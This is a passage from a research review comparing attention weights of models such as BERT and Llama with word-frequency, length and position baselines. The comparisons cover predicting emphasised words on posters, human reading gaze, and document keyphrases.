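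Drops of this size are within the normal variation between sets of texts. The inverse count, which involved no selection, rose by 0.022. Huang, Feng and colleagues (2020), in *ERNIE at SemEval-2020 Task 10*, split the training and validation data into eight parts, each about as large as the validation set, and trained and tested the same model in turn. Its score ranged from 0.767 to 0.801. Selection thus accounts for perhaps 0.01 to 0.02 of the validation score, and the test comparison removes it.

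Even with a separate test set, a designer would need annotated texts to know to use head 4 in layer 15 of BERT-large. The second-best combination in that model scored 0.598 on validation, above TF-IDF but 0.044 below the best. Shin and colleagues conclude that a few heads specialise in emphasis and that a gap separates them from the others. If so, a head picked at random is likely to score much lower than 0.629. TF-IDF needs no such search, so it doesn't use the labels that the attention method relies on.

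Soon after co-writing the emphasis study, Taeuk Kim co-wrote a paper that criticises this procedure. In *Heads-up! Unsupervised Constituency Parsing via Self-Attention Heads*, Li, Kim and colleagues (2020) extracted the phrase structure of sentences from attention. They argued that earlier methods, including Kim's own, were "not truly unsupervised" because they used annotated sentences to find the right heads, and that training an ordinary supervised parser on those annotations can give better results. The supervised emphasis model's test score of 0.750 suggests that the same holds for posters, although that model had the 2,741 training texts to learn from.

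Their alternative ranks heads by how well each head's attention groups the words of a sentence into nested phrases. This performed as well as a single head chosen with labels, but worse than an ensemble chosen with labels. *Discourse Structure Extraction from Pre-Trained and Fine-Tuned Language Models in Dialogues* (2023) uses a similar criterion, selecting the head whose attention most strongly supports the tree built from it.

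Emphasised words do not form a tree, so neither criterion carries over directly. A label-free score from *Listening to the Wise Few* (2024) might carry over. For multiple-choice questions, it multiplies the average attention a head gives to the answer options by the share of questions on which the head's top option differs from its most frequent choice. Many of the best-performing heads also ranked high on this score. A version for posters would rule out GPT-2's head, which always chooses the first word. But it would not distinguish a head that responds to importance from one that responds to rarity, since both would choose different words in different texts.

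### What the baselines left out

Shin and colleagues tested only one formula for each frequency baseline, the inverse count and TF-IDF, and counted words over the 2,741 training texts. These contain 32,399 tokens, and Bestgen notes that most of the tokens in the task's data appear only once. The inverse count gives all such words the same score of 1. TF-IDF hardly separates them either. If no word repeats within a text, TF-IDF ranks its words by IDF alone, which is 7.2 for a word found in one training text and 7.9 for a word found in none. The order of two uncommon words therefore often depends on whether one of them happened to occur in a single other slogan.

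Such a baseline can place "friendship" above "the", but it can't reliably rank "friendship" against "spider". Much of the task consists of choosing between content words like these. Bestgen observes that slogans are so short that almost every word apart from the grammatical ones is important. Counts from a large corpus would give a stable order among the uncommon words, but it is uncertain how much that would help. Shirani and colleagues point out that people do not always emphasise the rarest words and often prefer an emotional adjective, such as "Hot" in "Hot Summer". A fair comparison would test several corpora and formulas for the frequency baseline, select the best using the same validation labels as for the attention measure, and then compare the two on the test set.

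The study also did not compare words of equal frequency, which would show whether the head ranks important rare words above unimportant ones. It did not include a part-of-speech baseline either. This is a serious omission, because ranking grammatical words low improves a measure's score considerably. Of the 289 occurrences of "that" in the training and validation texts, 96.5% got at most two votes out of nine, and none got more than five. A rule that ranks nouns, verbs and adjectives above all other words might score well without using attention or word counts.

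Some indirect evidence comes from a conditional random field, a simple statistical model for labelling sequences, which Shirani and colleagues trained on the identity, suffix, shape and part of speech of each word and its neighbours. On the poster texts alone, its four Match scores average 0.661, about the same as the attention ensemble's 0.666 on all the test texts. The two numbers are not strictly comparable, because the poster texts are shorter and so easier to score well on, and because the conditional random field learned from labels. Still, the result shows that a model using simple word features can score about this well without a language model.

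Word position is another untested cue. GPT-2's head happens to provide a baseline for position because it always ranks the first word highest. This choice was correct for 22% of the validation texts, compared with 17% for a random choice and 31% for TF-IDF. Position alone is therefore a weak guide to the top word, but a score could combine it with other cues.

Capital letters and hashtags could matter more. Huang and colleagues found that the average word in the task had an emphasis score of 0.284, compared with 0.369 for words with an initial capital and 0.611 for words with a hashtag. But capitals cannot explain the lead of the best heads, because the top models were "uncased" versions, which convert all text to lower case before processing it. In all three English pairs that Shin and colleagues tested, the uncased version did better than the one that keeps capitals, for example by 0.642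 to 0.624 for BERT-large. Converting to lower case does not remove hashtags, so they could account for part of the lead on the texts that contain them.

Annotators sometimes emphasise a whole phrase, including its grammatical words, as in "university of life". Word counts from any corpus will rank "of" near the bottom, whereas an attention head could in principle respond to the whole phrase. This is a plausible source of the head's advantage, but Shin and colleagues did not measure how often annotators emphasised such phrases.

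### Other entries and later work on emphasis

The attention scores were low compared with those of the other systems. The winning team, Huang and colleagues, reached 0.823 on the test set with an ensemble of fine-tuned models, followed by Morio and colleagues with 0.814 and Singhal and colleagues with 0.810. The organisers' baseline, the BiLSTM network, scored 0.750. Bestgen scored 0.756 by feeding the internal vectors of two pretrained models, BERT and ELMo, to a decision-tree method. The attention ensemble scored 0.666, close to the 0.659 that Hossu and Parde report in *UIC-NLP at SemEval-2020 Task 10* for a recurrent network trained on the emphasis labels.

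Matching one trained network is a respectable result for a method that involves no training. But labels help more when a system learns from them than when it only uses them to pick a head. On the validation set, BERT-large's best head scored 0.642, while the version fine-tuned by Singhal and colleagues scored 0.789. These scores are 0.315 and 0.462 above that of a random order, so reading one head's attention weights achieved about two thirds of the gain from fine-tuning.

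Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, tested a stronger lexical baseline on audiobook recordings. Software had labelled each word as non-prominent, prominent or very prominent, according to its pitch, loudness and length. The baseline gives each word the label it most often has in the training data. Like a count table, it ignores context, but it learns directly from emphasis labels. It was correct for 62.0% of the words, and the best fine-tuned text model was correct for 68.8%. Large language models prompted to label the words in a sentence did no better than the baseline. DeepSeek-V4-Pro reached 60.5%, and Qwen3.8 27B, an open model, reached 62.0% with 500 examples in the prompt.

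The internal vectors of Qwen3.8 contained more information about emphasis. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a model's vectors as input, and it reached 66.7% on the best layer. The same probe reached 62.9% on the layer that represents each word without its context, so context accounts for about four points.

They then examined 948 words that are prominent in some sentences and not in others, and measured how often each method scored a prominent occurrence of a word above a non-prominent one. Guessing would be right half the time. The probe on the contextual layer was right 69% of the time, and the probe on the context-free layer 52%. Word frequency cannot contribute to this result, because both occurrences are the same word.

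These experiments used trained probes and spoken prominence, so they are not direct evidence about attention weights on posters. They make it plausible that a BERT head could use information about emphasis that word counts don't contain, though perhaps only a modest amount, since a context-free lookup came within seven points of the best text model.

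## Does attention predict where readers look better than word frequency does?

In most comparisons, attention predicts where readers look no better than word frequency does. Frequency matches or beats attention scores on English newspaper articles and film reviews, and word length is often a better predictor than either. The clearest exception is BERT's attention flow on Wikipedia sentences, which agrees with readers' gaze considerably better than frequency does. Newer models that process text only from left to right have mostly done worse than BERT.

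### What eye trackers record

A reader's eyes rest on a word for about 200 to 250 milliseconds (a fixation), then jump some seven to nine characters ahead (a saccade), as Hahn and Keller (2016) explain in *Modeling Human Reading with Neural Attention*. Some saccades go backwards. Readers also skip about 40% of the words in the Dundee corpus, which contains recordings of ten people reading British newspaper articles.

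Researchers derive several measures from these recordings. First fixation duration is how long the eyes rest on a word the first time, while total reading time also includes later returns to it. To turn total reading time into an importance score, researchers usually divide each word's time by the total for the sentence and average the result over all readers. If a reader skips "the" in "The volcano erupted", then spends 300 milliseconds on "volcano" and 200 on "erupted", that reader's scores are 0, 0.6 and 0.4.

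Readers spend more time on long words, which have more letters to take in and are less likely to be skipped. Rare words take longer to recognise. Mouratidi and Poesio (2025), in *Comparing Eye-gaze and Transformer Attention Mechanisms in Reading Tasks*, add that readers spend less time on function words such as "of" and on words that the preceding text makes predictable. The usual measure of unpredictability is surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a language model gives a word in its context. A word can get more time for any of these reasons without mattering much. In "approximately ten", a reader may well spend longer on "approximately", although "ten" carries the information.

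Researchers who model reading times routinely include word length and frequency in their regressions, according to *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times* (2026). They then add the signal they are studying and check whether the fit improves. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) includes the length and frequency of the current word and the two before it, because a difficult word can also slow reading of the words that follow. As a stricter check, it gives every distinct word its own term in the regression. These terms account for everything that stays constant across a word's occurrences, including length and frequency, so any remaining improvement has to come from context.

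Controlling for word properties can make an apparent effect disappear. In *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (2026), a language model generated texts meant to be easier or harder to read, and reading times changed. Word length and the share of people who know each word fully explained the change for native speakers, but an effect remained for non-native readers.

### A network that learns which words to skip

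Hahn and Keller built a network called NEAT to test the idea that readers try to understand a text while looking at as few words as possible. One part of NEAT goes through the text and predicts each next word, and another part tries to reconstruct the whole text afterwards. Between them, an attention module decides for each word whether to read or skip it. It bases the decision on the word itself, its predictability and the text so far. Training minimises

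$$\mathbb{E}\big[L(\omega\mid w)+\alpha\,\lVert\omega\rVert_1\big]$$

where $w$ is the text, $\omega$ is a list with a 1 for every word that NEAT reads and a 0 for every word it skips, and $L$ is the penalty for poor prediction and reconstruction. The last term charges a fixed price $\alpha$ for each word read. NEAT learned from about 200 million words of *Daily Mail* articles and no gaze data. Its attention is a yes-or-no choice, unlike the graded weights of a transformer head, so the results apply only indirectly to BERT.

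To test NEAT on the Dundee corpus, Hahn and Keller adjusted its probabilities to the readers' overall fixation rate and predicted a fixation wherever the probability exceeded one half. For word frequency, length and surprisal, they set a cut-off that gave the same overall rate.

| Basis of the prediction | Fixations and skips predicted correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| Chance, at the readers' fixation rate | 52.6 |
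| NEAT | 63.7 |
| Surprisal | 64.1 |
| Word frequency | 67.9 |
| Word length | 68.4 |
| Another reader's fixations | 69.5 |
| Best model trained on gaze data | 69.9 |

NEAT predicts fixations well above chance, but chance is a low baseline here. Readers fixated 61.3% of the test words, so always predicting a fixation would be right about 61% of the time, only two or three percentage points less often than NEAT. A frequency cut-off achieves about 90% of the improvement over chance that comes from using another reader's fixations as the predictor, while NEAT achieves about two thirds. Hahn and Keller conclude that frequency and length already explain most skipping, but point out in NEAT's favour that they did not program it to take frequency into account.

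Hahn and Keller also looked for patterns that word frequency doesn't explain. People are less likely to fixate a word if they have just fixated the previous one. In the human data, the chance of a fixation after another fixation is 0.85 times the overall chance. The ratio is 0.81 for NEAT and 0.91 for the frequency cut-off, which reproduces part of the pattern because common and rare words tend to alternate. NEAT is only slightly closer to the human ratio, but its dependence on the previous word is more than a by-product of frequency. When they modelled NEAT's fixation probabilities, including whether it had read the previous word greatly improved the fit, even with word frequency already in the model.

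The fixation rates for different word classes show a larger difference:

| Word class | Readers (%) | NEAT (%) | Word frequency (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 80.3 | 69.8 | 98.7 |
| Numerals | 63.3 | 71.5 | 99.5 |
| Verbs | 66.7 | 64.7 | 74.4 |
| Determiners | 45.2 | 44.8 | 22.9 |
| Conjunctions | 36.7 | 50.7 | 14.6 |

Over all eleven classes, the mean squared error is 57 for NEAT and 450 for frequency, or typical errors of about 8 and 21 percentage points. Yet the two rank the classes almost equally well, with rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.84. The frequency predictor's rates are extreme at least partly because its cut-off treats each word as either certain to be fixated or certain to be skipped, whereas NEAT produces probabilities. Using a curve to convert frequency into a probability would probably have removed much of the gap in error.

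Hahn and Keller also used NEAT to predict how long readers looked at the words they fixated. Adding surprisal to a regression with length, frequency and several other controls improved a measure of fit by 867 when surprisal was computed from only the words NEAT had read, by 832 when it was computed from randomly chosen words, and by 980 when it was computed from all the words. Choosing words with NEAT rather than at random thus contributed little to the prediction of reading times.

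NEAT's fixation probabilities correlate more strongly with word frequency than human readers' do, and less strongly with word length. The correlation with the logarithm of word frequency is −0.76 for NEAT and −0.61 for the readers, while the correlation with word length is 0.52 for NEAT and 0.66 for the readers.

### BERT's attention and its gradients

*A Cross-lingual Comparison of Human and Model Relative Word Importance* (Morger, Brandl and colleagues, 2022) extended a 2021 study of English to other languages. The 2021 study compared gaze with two signals from BERT: attention in the last layer and gradient saliency, which does not use attention weights as scores. To compute saliency, the researchers masked each word in turn and measured how strongly small changes to each input vector would affect the model's score for the correct word. A word's saliency is the sum of these effects.

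The gaze data came from GECO, in which 14 people read an entire Agatha Christie novel, and from ZuCo, in which 30 people read sentences from film reviews and Wikipedia. The main results table has only one baseline, a shuffled version of the model's scores, which correlates with gaze at 0.00. Any sensitivity to rare or long words is enough to beat that. The same study also reports how well length and frequency correlate with gaze, however, so a fairer comparison is possible. All these figures are rank correlations, computed for each sentence and then averaged:

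| Score | GECO | ZuCo |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, last-layer attention | 0.18 | 0.11 |
| BERT, gradient saliency | 0.54 | 0.68 |
| Word length | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| Word frequency | −0.36 | −0.52 |

The correlation for frequency is negative because readers spend less time on common words. Ranking words by rarity instead, for example by inverse count, would reverse the sign and give correlations of about 0.36 and 0.52. That is far better than BERT's attention and also better than that of ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT, whose correlations of 0.26 and 0.37 were the highest for attention in the study.

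Saliency predicts gaze better than frequency does, by 0.18 and 0.16, but word length predicts it better than saliency on both datasets. BERT's saliency correlates with word length at 0.65 and 0.72, so length could account for much of saliency's agreement with gaze. A partial correlation would be needed to tell how much agreement remains after controlling for length. The study concludes that saliency may be a cognitively more plausible measure than attention. Its figures support ranking saliency above attention, but not the stronger claim that saliency captures what readers find important.

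### Attention flow on film reviews and Wikipedia

Last-layer attention is only one possible readout, and it predicts where readers look poorly. In *Do Transformer Models Show Similar Attention Patterns to Task-Specific Human Gaze?*, Brandl, Eberle and colleagues (2022) used attention flow, which traces the weights back through all the layers. They also included a proper frequency baseline, the negative logarithm of each word's probability in the British National Corpus.

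Their gaze data came from the 12 readers in the first version of ZuCo, who had a task to do. They judged the sentiment of 400 film-review sentences, and looked for specified relations, such as a person's employer, in 407 sentences from Wikipedia. Brandl and colleagues compared total fixation times with scores from BERT, from its successor RoBERTa and from T5, a model that produces text as output. They added the E-Z Reader, a long-established simulation of eye movements that combines word predictability with rules about how the eyes behave. The table gives rank correlations, calculated either over all the words at once or for each sentence and then averaged:

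| Score | Film reviews, all words | Film reviews, by sentence | Wikipedia, all words | Wikipedia, by sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequency | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| E-Z Reader | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| BERT, attention flow | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| RoBERTa, attention flow | 0.51 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| T5, attention flow | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| BERT, last-layer attention | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

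On film reviews, word frequency predicts where readers look better than attention flow from BERT, RoBERTa or T5. Its lead over BERT shrinks from 0.04 to 0.01 when the correlation is calculated by sentence, so those two are better described as tied. On Wikipedia, BERT's attention flow beats frequency by 0.15 whichever way the correlation is calculated. RoBERTa and T5 only match frequency there, so the advantage is specific to BERT. Brandl and colleagues leave open why BERT does better than the other two models.

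Frequency probably does worse on Wikipedia partly because of names. Proper nouns are rare, so the baseline gives them very high scores, and Brandl and colleagues found that it overestimates how long people look at them. The relation-search task is a less likely explanation. Readers saw 48 of the Wikipedia sentences both with the task and in ordinary reading, and BERT's flow beat frequency by a similar margin each time (0.62 to 0.49 with the task, 0.69 to 0.58 without). For comparison, the readers' own fixation times in the two conditions correlated at 0.72.

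Several results suggest that attention flow predicts gaze mostly by capturing simple properties of words. BERT's first layer has barely begun to combine words into larger meanings, yet flow through it alone correlates with gaze at 0.62 on film reviews and 0.55 on Wikipedia, almost exactly as well as flow through all twelve layers. Fine-tuning BERT on the readers' task made no difference. Within a single word class on the film reviews, the correlation is weak, at 0.16 for both nouns and verbs and 0.12 for proper nouns. Much of the overall correlation of 0.62 must therefore come from telling content words apart from function words, which word counts also do well.

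Brandl and colleagues did not include word length as a baseline, although they note that transformers fail to capture its effect on gaze. In the 2021 study, word length had a correlation of 0.75 with gaze on a larger version of the same corpus, which suggests that it would predict gaze better than BERT's attention flow on both kinds of text.

### Adding words in order of rarity

Brandl and colleagues compared the same scores with each word's influence on a model's own prediction, as well as with gaze. They used a form of erasure test called input reduction. They fed each sentence piece by piece to BERT models fine-tuned to classify sentiment or relations, starting with the highest-scoring word, and recorded the model's probability for the correct answer after each addition. The better a score identifies the words that the model needs, the faster this probability rises.

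Word rarity agreed best with readers over all the words of the film reviews, but adding the rarest words first did worse than adding words at random. Rarity was therefore a poor guide to the words that a sentiment classifier relies on. For example, a director's surname may be the rarest word in a review and hold readers' gaze, but it doesn't indicate whether the reviewer liked the film.

The best orders came from tracing predictions back to the input words in two small networks that Brandl and colleagues had trained from scratch on the same tasks. On the reviews, one network tended to put adjectives first, while most of the other scores started with nouns. But the two networks' scores agreed poorly with gaze, at 0.27 and 0.39 on the reviews, and were concentrated on a few words, whereas attention flow, like human gaze, was spread over many.

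On sentiment, ordering words by human gaze worked about as well as ordering them by the E-Z Reader's simulated gaze. On relations, it worked better than every other order except those from the two small networks, perhaps because people who know which relation to look for spend more time on the words that express it.

### Four languages and the problem of sentence length

Morger and colleagues repeated the comparison in English, Dutch, German and Russian with versions of BERT for each language. In all four languages, first-layer attention, attention flow and gradient saliency correlated strongly with total reading time, while last-layer attention correlated weakly.

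In both German and Russian, the best model scores predicted gaze about as well as word frequency did, but less well than word length. In German, they correlated with gaze at about 0.8, compared with 0.85 for length and −0.78 for frequency. In Russian, they reached about 0.5, compared with 0.61 for length and −0.51 for frequency. Like NEAT, the models also correlated with frequency more strongly than the readers' gaze did. The saliency of the Russian BERT, for example, correlated with frequency at −0.78.

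Morger and colleagues added up the scores of each word's pieces, which favours long and rare words and may have helped the models. Brandl and colleagues instead took the highest score among the pieces, so summing cannot explain their results.

Morger and colleagues then fitted regressions to find out how much of the variation in relative reading time each measure explains ($R^2$, where 1 means all of it). The attention scores here come from the first layer of the BERT for each language:

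| Corpus | Words per sentence | Frequency and length | Attention | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English (GECO) | 1 to 69 | 0.14 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| English (ZuCo) | 1 to 68 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Dutch (GECO) | 1 to 60 | 0.16 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| German | 5 to 51 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Russian | 5 to 13 | 0.49 | 0.10 | 0.51 |

Attention scores much higher than word frequency in these regressions everywhere except in Russian, but sentence length probably inflates its scores. Even last-layer attention, which hardly agrees with readers within a sentence, does almost as well, with 0.59 on the English novel. Relative reading times add up to 1 in each sentence, so they average a third in a three-word sentence and a thirtieth in a thirty-word sentence. Attention shares shrink with sentence length in the same way, while a word's frequency and number of letters do not. Attention can therefore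 help predict reading times across a corpus by reflecting sentence length, even if it doesn't show which words in a sentence matter.

The Russian corpus is the best test because its sentences are of similar length. There, attention explains 0.10 on its own and raises the total from 0.49 to 0.51 when added to word frequency and word length. A regression that also included sentence length could answer the question for the other corpora.

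Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization*, found stronger evidence that attention predicts reading times beyond what word frequency explains. Their participants read whole passages to answer a question that they already knew. The researchers fitted a regression to predict reading times from all 144 attention weights that each word has in BERT and two similar models, rather than from a single readout. The prediction scored about 0.5, higher than predictions from the word's place on the screen or from its length, frequency and surprisal. After the researchers removed the effects of all these features from the reading times, attention still predicted the remainder at about 0.3. The score was about 0.2 after they also removed the effect of how relevant people judged each word to be to the question.

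This regression learned from gaze data how to weight the 144 heads, so it does not show that any one attention score works without such training. It also had far more free parameters than the regression on word features, and some of what remained could be nonlinear effects of length and frequency. Still, the results for different layers make sense. Weights in the shallow layers followed word features, while weights in the deep layers followed relevance to the question, but only in models fine-tuned to answer questions. Similarly, the question affected readers' rereading more than their first pass through the text.

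### Newer models

Most current language models are decoders, the GPT-type models that process text from left to right. The evidence so far suggests that decoders match human gaze less well than BERT does, even though human readers also move mostly from left to right.

Mouratidi and Poesio compared BERT with Llama 3.1-8B, a decoder with about seventy times as many parameters, on ZuCo's Wikipedia sentences. In ordinary reading, BERT's first-layer attention correlated with gaze at 0.69, and its attention flow at 0.74. Llama's attention correlation peaked at 0.40, in the second layer. Its attention flow correlated at −0.11, even after the researchers corrected for the extra weight that decoders give to early words. BERT uses context from both directions and Llama only from the left, but the models also differ in size and training, so the comparison cannot show which difference explains the gap.

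Mouratidi and Poesio also tested whether attention improves the prediction of gaze beyond word frequency, length, surprisal and the distinction between function and content words. For BERT, every attention measure improved the prediction, and so did gradient saliency. For Llama, raw attention and saliency helped, but attention flow mostly did not. Their gaze and attention values are again relative to the sentence, so sentence length may have produced part of the improvement, as it probably did for Morger and colleagues.

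*OASST-ETC Dataset* (2025) finds the same gap between encoders and decoders in eye-tracking recordings of 24 people reading chatbot answers. Attention in BERT and RoBERTa matched gaze more closely than attention in the decoders did. Llama 3 and 3.1 matched it less closely than the older Llama 2, so greater capability evidently does not make attention more like human gaze. The study does not compare attention with word frequency, but it reports a correlation of 0.43 between word length alone and total reading time.

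Decoders do somewhat better with gradients. Wu, Bolliger and colleagues (2024), in *An Eye Opener Regarding Task-Based Text Gradient Saliency*, computed saliency for seven models on ZuCo's film reviews and Wikipedia sentences. On the reviews, a fine-tuned BERT scored highest at 0.61, and the best decoder, the large version of GPT-2, reached 0.55. As baselines, the pretrained models without fine-tuning scored up to 0.59, and untrained copies with random weights scored 0.24 at most. But the frequency baseline of Brandl and colleagues reached 0.64 on the same reviews, higher than any of the seven models. On the Wikipedia sentences, BERT scored 0.53 and GPT-2 0.52, both above the 0.46 for frequency. Attention flow showed the same difference between the two kinds of text.

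Research from 2026 has mostly moved away from asking whether one attention score per word matches reading time. In *Beyond Static and Linear*, Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) altered the attention mechanism to imitate the limits of human memory. Limits that depend on the content of the words in between fit reading times best. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) uses a different internal signal, the network depth at which a model settles on a word. It measures how much this signal improves predictions for new text beyond a set of control variables, then repeats the test on untrained networks, where the improvement mostly disappears. Few studies of attention and gaze have applied checks this strict.

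Attention may be better suited to predicting backward eye movements than reading times, because an attention weight and a backward saccade each connect two words, while a word count gives one number per word. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, used attention between 7,421 pairs of words to predict how often 52 readers jumped back from one word to the other. They compared three decoders with versions also trained on images. The image-trained versions of Qwen2 and DeepSeek predicted the jumps slightly better than the originals, while the version of Mistral showed no reliable difference. These comparisons are between models, so they do not show how much of the prediction a simple rule could match, such as one based on the words' lengths and the distance between them.

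*Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) removes the effect of word frequency by using abstract symbols instead of words. People and 17 language models were given sequences of these symbols and asked for the next one. In all 17 models, a group of heads that the study calls novelty heads correlated positively with human gaze. Both the people and these heads concentrated on the one earlier place where the correct answer had appeared. A second group, the repetition heads, correlated negatively with gaze in every model. Attention can therefore resemble gaze for reasons other than word rarity, at least in selected heads and on a task where finding the answer depends on looking in the right place.

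## Do attention-based keyword extractors beat TF-IDF on whole documents?

Attention-based keyword extractors beat TF-IDF by a wide margin in their developers' published comparisons, but the TF-IDF scores in those comparisons are unusually low. Against a better implementation of TF-IDF, the best attention method leads by only about four or five points out of 100, and an earlier one scores lower than TF-IDF. Important words in documents also tend to recur and to appear early, two simple cues that posters and single sentences mostly lack.

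### Keyphrases and how to score them

Keyphrases are the words and short phrases that represent a document's main concepts, and digital libraries use them for indexing and search. An extraction program usually lists candidate phrases, scores them and returns the highest-scoring ones. The candidates in *Large-Scale Evaluation of Keyphrase Extraction Models* (Gallina, Boudin and Daille, 2020) were sequences of up to five words made up of nouns and the adjectives before them. Researchers compare the program's output with keyphrases chosen by the document's authors, other readers or professional indexers.

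The usual measure is F1, which combines precision $P$ (the share of returned phrases that are in the labels) and recall $R$ (the share of labelled phrases that the program returned):

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Researchers multiply F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, by 100 and compute it for a program's top 5, 10 or 15 phrases. Suppose a paper has 15 labelled phrases and three of the program's top five are among them. Precision is 3/5, recall is 3/15 and F1 is 30. Even if all five were correct, F1 would be only 50, so F1 values are comparable only for the same documents and the same number of returned phrases. Some labelled phrases never occur in the text, so no method that copies phrases from the document can find them. They make up 22% of the labels in Inspec, a widely used set of abstracts.

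### From attention weights to phrase scores

Ding and Luo (2021), in *AttentionRank*, were the first to extract keyphrases with attention weights from a pretrained BERT. They process one sentence at a time and add up the weights that each word receives from the words in its sentence. They then sum these totals over the words in a phrase and over all the sentences that contain the phrase. This sum makes up 80% of the phrase's final score, and the rest measures how similar the phrase's vectors are to the document's. Their formulas do not specify a layer or head. They tuned one setting for each dataset, the maximum number of documents in which a candidate may occur.

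In 2023, Kang and Shin introduced SAMRank, which scores phrases by the attention they receive in a single head. The user has to find a good head first, and as López, Tang and Shimada (2024), in *Attention-Seeker*, point out, documents normally come without labels to guide the choice. They therefore ran SAMRank on the average of all heads in Llama 3-8B, a decoder with 32 layers. Their own method, Attention-Seeker, uses the same model but weights the heads automatically. For a short document, it works as follows:

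1. Mark each token that belongs to a candidate phrase with a 1 and every other token with a 0.
2. For each candidate token's row in a head's matrix, add up the weights on marked tokens. Count the rows of all other tokens as 0.
3. Average these sums over all rows to get the head's relevance.
4. Multiply each row by its own sum and by the head's relevance, then add up the rows from all heads. The result is one score per token.
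5. Replace the 1s with the candidate tokens' scores and repeat steps 2 to 4.
6. Add up the scores of each phrase's tokens. If the phrase is a single word, divide by its number of occurrences.

For example, the sentence "The volcano buried the village" has the candidates "volcano" and "village". In one head, the "volcano" row might have 0.5 of its weight on the two candidates and the "village" row 0.6. The head's relevance is then (0.5 + 0.6)/5 = 0.22, and the "village" row is multiplied by 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.132 in the total. In a head that puts most of its weight on "the", each of the two rows might have only 0.1 on the candidates, which gives a relevance of 0.04 and a factor of 0.004. The "village" row therefore counts 33 times as much in the first head as in the second. This weighting uses no labels, but in the first round it favours heads that put weight on noun phrases, whether or not they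 are important.

The table gives the F1 scores that López and colleagues report for the top 5, 10 and 15 phrases. The abstracts average under 200 words and the full papers over 8,000.

| Dataset | TF-IDF | AttentionRank | SAMRank | Attention-Seeker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspec (abstracts) | 11.3 / 13.9 / 13.8 | 24.5 / 32.2 / 34.5 | 34.3 / 38.2 / 38.1 | 35.5 / 40.1 / 39.2 |
| SemEval-2017 (abstracts) | 12.7 / 16.3 / 16.7 | 23.6 / 34.4 / 38.2 | 24.7 / 33.5 / 37.0 | 25.4 / 34.5 / 38.5 |
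| SemEval-2010 (full papers) | 2.8 / 3.5 / 3.9 | 11.4 / 15.1 / 16.7 | 17.9 / 21.0 / 22.1 | 19.0 / 23.1 / 23.8 |
| Krapivin (full papers) | not reported | not reported | 17.4 / 16.8 / 15.2 | 20.8 / 18.3 / 16.2 |

By these figures, TF-IDF performs very poorly, especially on full papers. The choice of attention heads matters much less than it did for emphasis on posters. On abstracts, the plain average of all heads comes within two points of the weighted version.

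### A stronger TF-IDF

Gallina and colleagues re-implemented a range of extractors and ran them with the same preprocessing on nine datasets, because earlier studies had used setups too different to compare. Their TF-IDF scored 36.5 on Inspec and 17.7 on SemEval-2010 for the top ten phrases, compared with 13.9 and 3.5 in the table above. Against these scores, Attention-Seeker's lead over TF-IDF shrinks from 26 points to under 4 on Inspec and from almost 20 to just over 5 on SemEval-2010, and AttentionRank scores below TF-IDF on both.

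Scores from the two studies may not be directly comparable, since the teams might have matched phrases or handled missing labels differently, but three other methods appear in both studies and provide a check. TextRank ranks words by their links to neighbouring words, PositionRank also uses their place in the text, and EmbedRank compares phrase and document vectors. On Inspec, PositionRank scored 34.2 for Gallina and colleagues and 32.9 in the comparison by López and colleagues, while EmbedRank scored 35.6 and 37.1. TextRank fell from 35.8 to 25.1, but the lower figure may be a misprint, because the same comparison lists 27.0 for the top five phrases and 36.7 for the top 15. On SemEval-2010, all three methods scored higher in the newer comparison, while TF-IDF scored only a fifth as high. Stricter scoring is therefore unlikely to explain the low TF-IDF score. A more likely cause is the implementation,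 such as the reference corpus or the rule for combining word scores into phrase scores.

The newer comparison itself contains a hint that counting can do better. YAKE, a method that combines word frequency with position, capital letters and neighbouring words, scored 14.4 on SemEval-2010 for the top ten phrases, about four times as high as TF-IDF and close to AttentionRank's 15.1. (The AttentionRank figure comes from 243 papers and the others from 100, so the small gap means little.)

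None of the models that Gallina and colleagues tested beat the baselines significantly on all nine datasets. CopyRNN, a neural network trained on hundreds of thousands of labelled documents, scored 39.3 to TF-IDF's 9.6 on one set of news articles, but 10.5 to TF-IDF's 23.3 on another. Their study provides a better baseline, but it did not test any method that takes scores from a transformer's attention weights, so it does not show whether such methods beat TF-IDF.

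Scores also depend on who chose the keyphrases. Gallina and colleagues had keyphrases from both indexers and authors for 55 abstracts. TF-IDF scored 34.6 against the indexers' keyphrases and 14.2 against the authors'. That gap is several times larger than any attention method's lead over a good TF-IDF baseline.

### Position as a second baseline

Writers usually put their main ideas first, so Gallina and colleagues included a baseline that returns the first candidate phrases in the document. For the top ten phrases, it beat TF-IDF on five of the nine datasets, including two of the three sets of news articles. On SemEval-2010, it scored 13.8, within two points of AttentionRank, without using word counts, training or a model.

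Position and frequency also work well together. Kea, a simple classifier from 1999, uses only a phrase's TF-IDF and where it first occurs. After training on labelled documents, it beat both baselines on eight of the nine datasets. On SemEval-2010 it scored 19.5, only 1.5 points below SAMRank with Llama 3, although SAMRank used no labels. Published baseline scores can be unreliable, however. Gallina and colleagues found earlier reports of 2.6 and 19.3 for Kea on the same dataset.

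An attention score can reflect where a word appears in the document. Llama 3 is a decoder, so its attention favours early words. In a document that opens with its main topic, this bias would raise the scores of the right phrases. The formulas of López and colleagues do not correct for it.

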